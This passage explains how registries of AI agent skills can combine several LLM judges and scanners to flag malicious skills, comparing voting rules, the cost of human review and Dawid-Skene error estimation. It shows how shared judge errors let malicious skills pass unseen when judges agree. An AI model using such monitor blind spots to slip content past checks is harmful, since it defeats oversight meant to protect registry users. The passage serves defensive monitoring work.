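When the judges' errors are independent, sending their disagreements to a person is by far the most accurate rule, but only about one in 100 of the skills the person reads is malicious. Shared errors halve the person's workload, but the panel then misses 13 times as many malicious skills, and the person never sees them because the judges agree. A registry that looked only at the workload could mistake this for an improvement. To find such errors, it would also have to give people a random sample of the skills that every judge passed.

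SkillSieve's rule of sending only two-to-one votes for "safe" to a person would reduce human review only slightly here. In most disagreements about benign skills, just one of the three judges flags the skill, so the person would still have 1,353 skills to read if the judges' errors were independent. SkillSieve needed only four reviews on its benchmark because its first two layers had already removed most benign skills and the second vote settled some disagreements.

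Scanners that combine fixed rules with a model face a similar choice. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's skill-scanner keeps every finding from its rules and lets the model add more, which amounts to "any flag blocks". Adding Qwen3.6 raised its recall from 36.1% to 95.1% and its false-positive rate from 12.0% to 17.8%. SkillSpector lets the model both add and discard findings. With Qwen3.6, its recall rose from 52.0% to 68.7% and its false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0%. With GPT-5.4, the false-positive rate rose to 22.2% instead, so letting the model discard findings helps only if it does discard them.

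Majority voting makes little sense for ClawHub's own scanners, which inspect different material. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues described, 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, and a majority rule would have passed all of them. Sending every disagreement to a person would take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, the 23,702 disagreements that Xiong and Zhang counted in a later snapshot would take nearly 4,000 hours to review.

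### Estimating error rates without true labels

The rules above give every judge an equal vote. A registry that knew each judge's recall and false-positive rate could give more weight to the better ones, but measuring those rates normally requires human labels, and Xiong and Zhang warn that a majority vote can't stand in for them. The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates the rates from the votes alone. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes its use on language-model judges. Applied to skills, it works like this:

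1. Take the majority verdict on each skill as a provisional label.
2. Using these labels, estimate the share of malicious skills (p) and each judge's recall (r) and false-positive rate (f).
3. Using these estimates, recalculate the probability that each skill is malicious.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. The odds that a skill is malicious start at p/(1 − p). Each flag multiplies the odds by r/f, and each pass multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), using the r and f of the judge that gave it. With the three judges and the registry in the table, a skill that all three flag has a 92% chance of being malicious. A skill that only two flag has a 14% chance, because malicious skills are rare.

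The error rates of three judges can be estimated without knowing any right answers. Their votes can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. This matches the model's seven unknowns: p, three recalls and three false-positive rates. The votes alone can't show which of the two groups is malicious, so the method needs a further assumption, for example that the majority is usually right.

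Multiplying the odds judge by judge is valid only if the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. Otherwise, the method counts the same evidence several times. In the half-shared case, only about 7% of the skills that all three judges flag are malicious, but the formula still gives 92% because the judges' individual error rates are unchanged.

Shared errors also distort the estimated error rates. In the earlier example, auditors A and B flag the same 12 skills, 10 of them harmless, while C catches 9 of the 10 malicious skills. Because A and B always agree, they always decide the majority verdict. The method therefore starts by estimating that A and B are perfect and that C has a recall of 17%, since C flags only 2 of the 12 skills that the majority calls malicious. Later rounds don't change these estimates, because the estimates fit the votes exactly. The true recall is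 20% for A and B and 90% for C.

Real panels fall between this case and independence. In Kohli's tests, the panel of nine judges was 8 to 22 points less accurate than independent judges with the same error rates would have been. Dawid-Skene and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when they were given the correct answers. Other methods try to model the dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), for instance, allows for judges that share a prompt or a way of failing.

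A small set of trusted labels is a more direct remedy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using one to measure shared errors and choose the voting rule before applying that rule to new data. For skills, the set needs enough malicious examples to show where the judges miss the same ones. If two judges each miss 20 of 100 malicious skills, they would both miss about 4 of the same skills if their errors were independent, and all 20 if their errors were fully shared. A hundred confirmed malicious skills are therefore enough to distinguish a useful second judge from a near-copy of the first.
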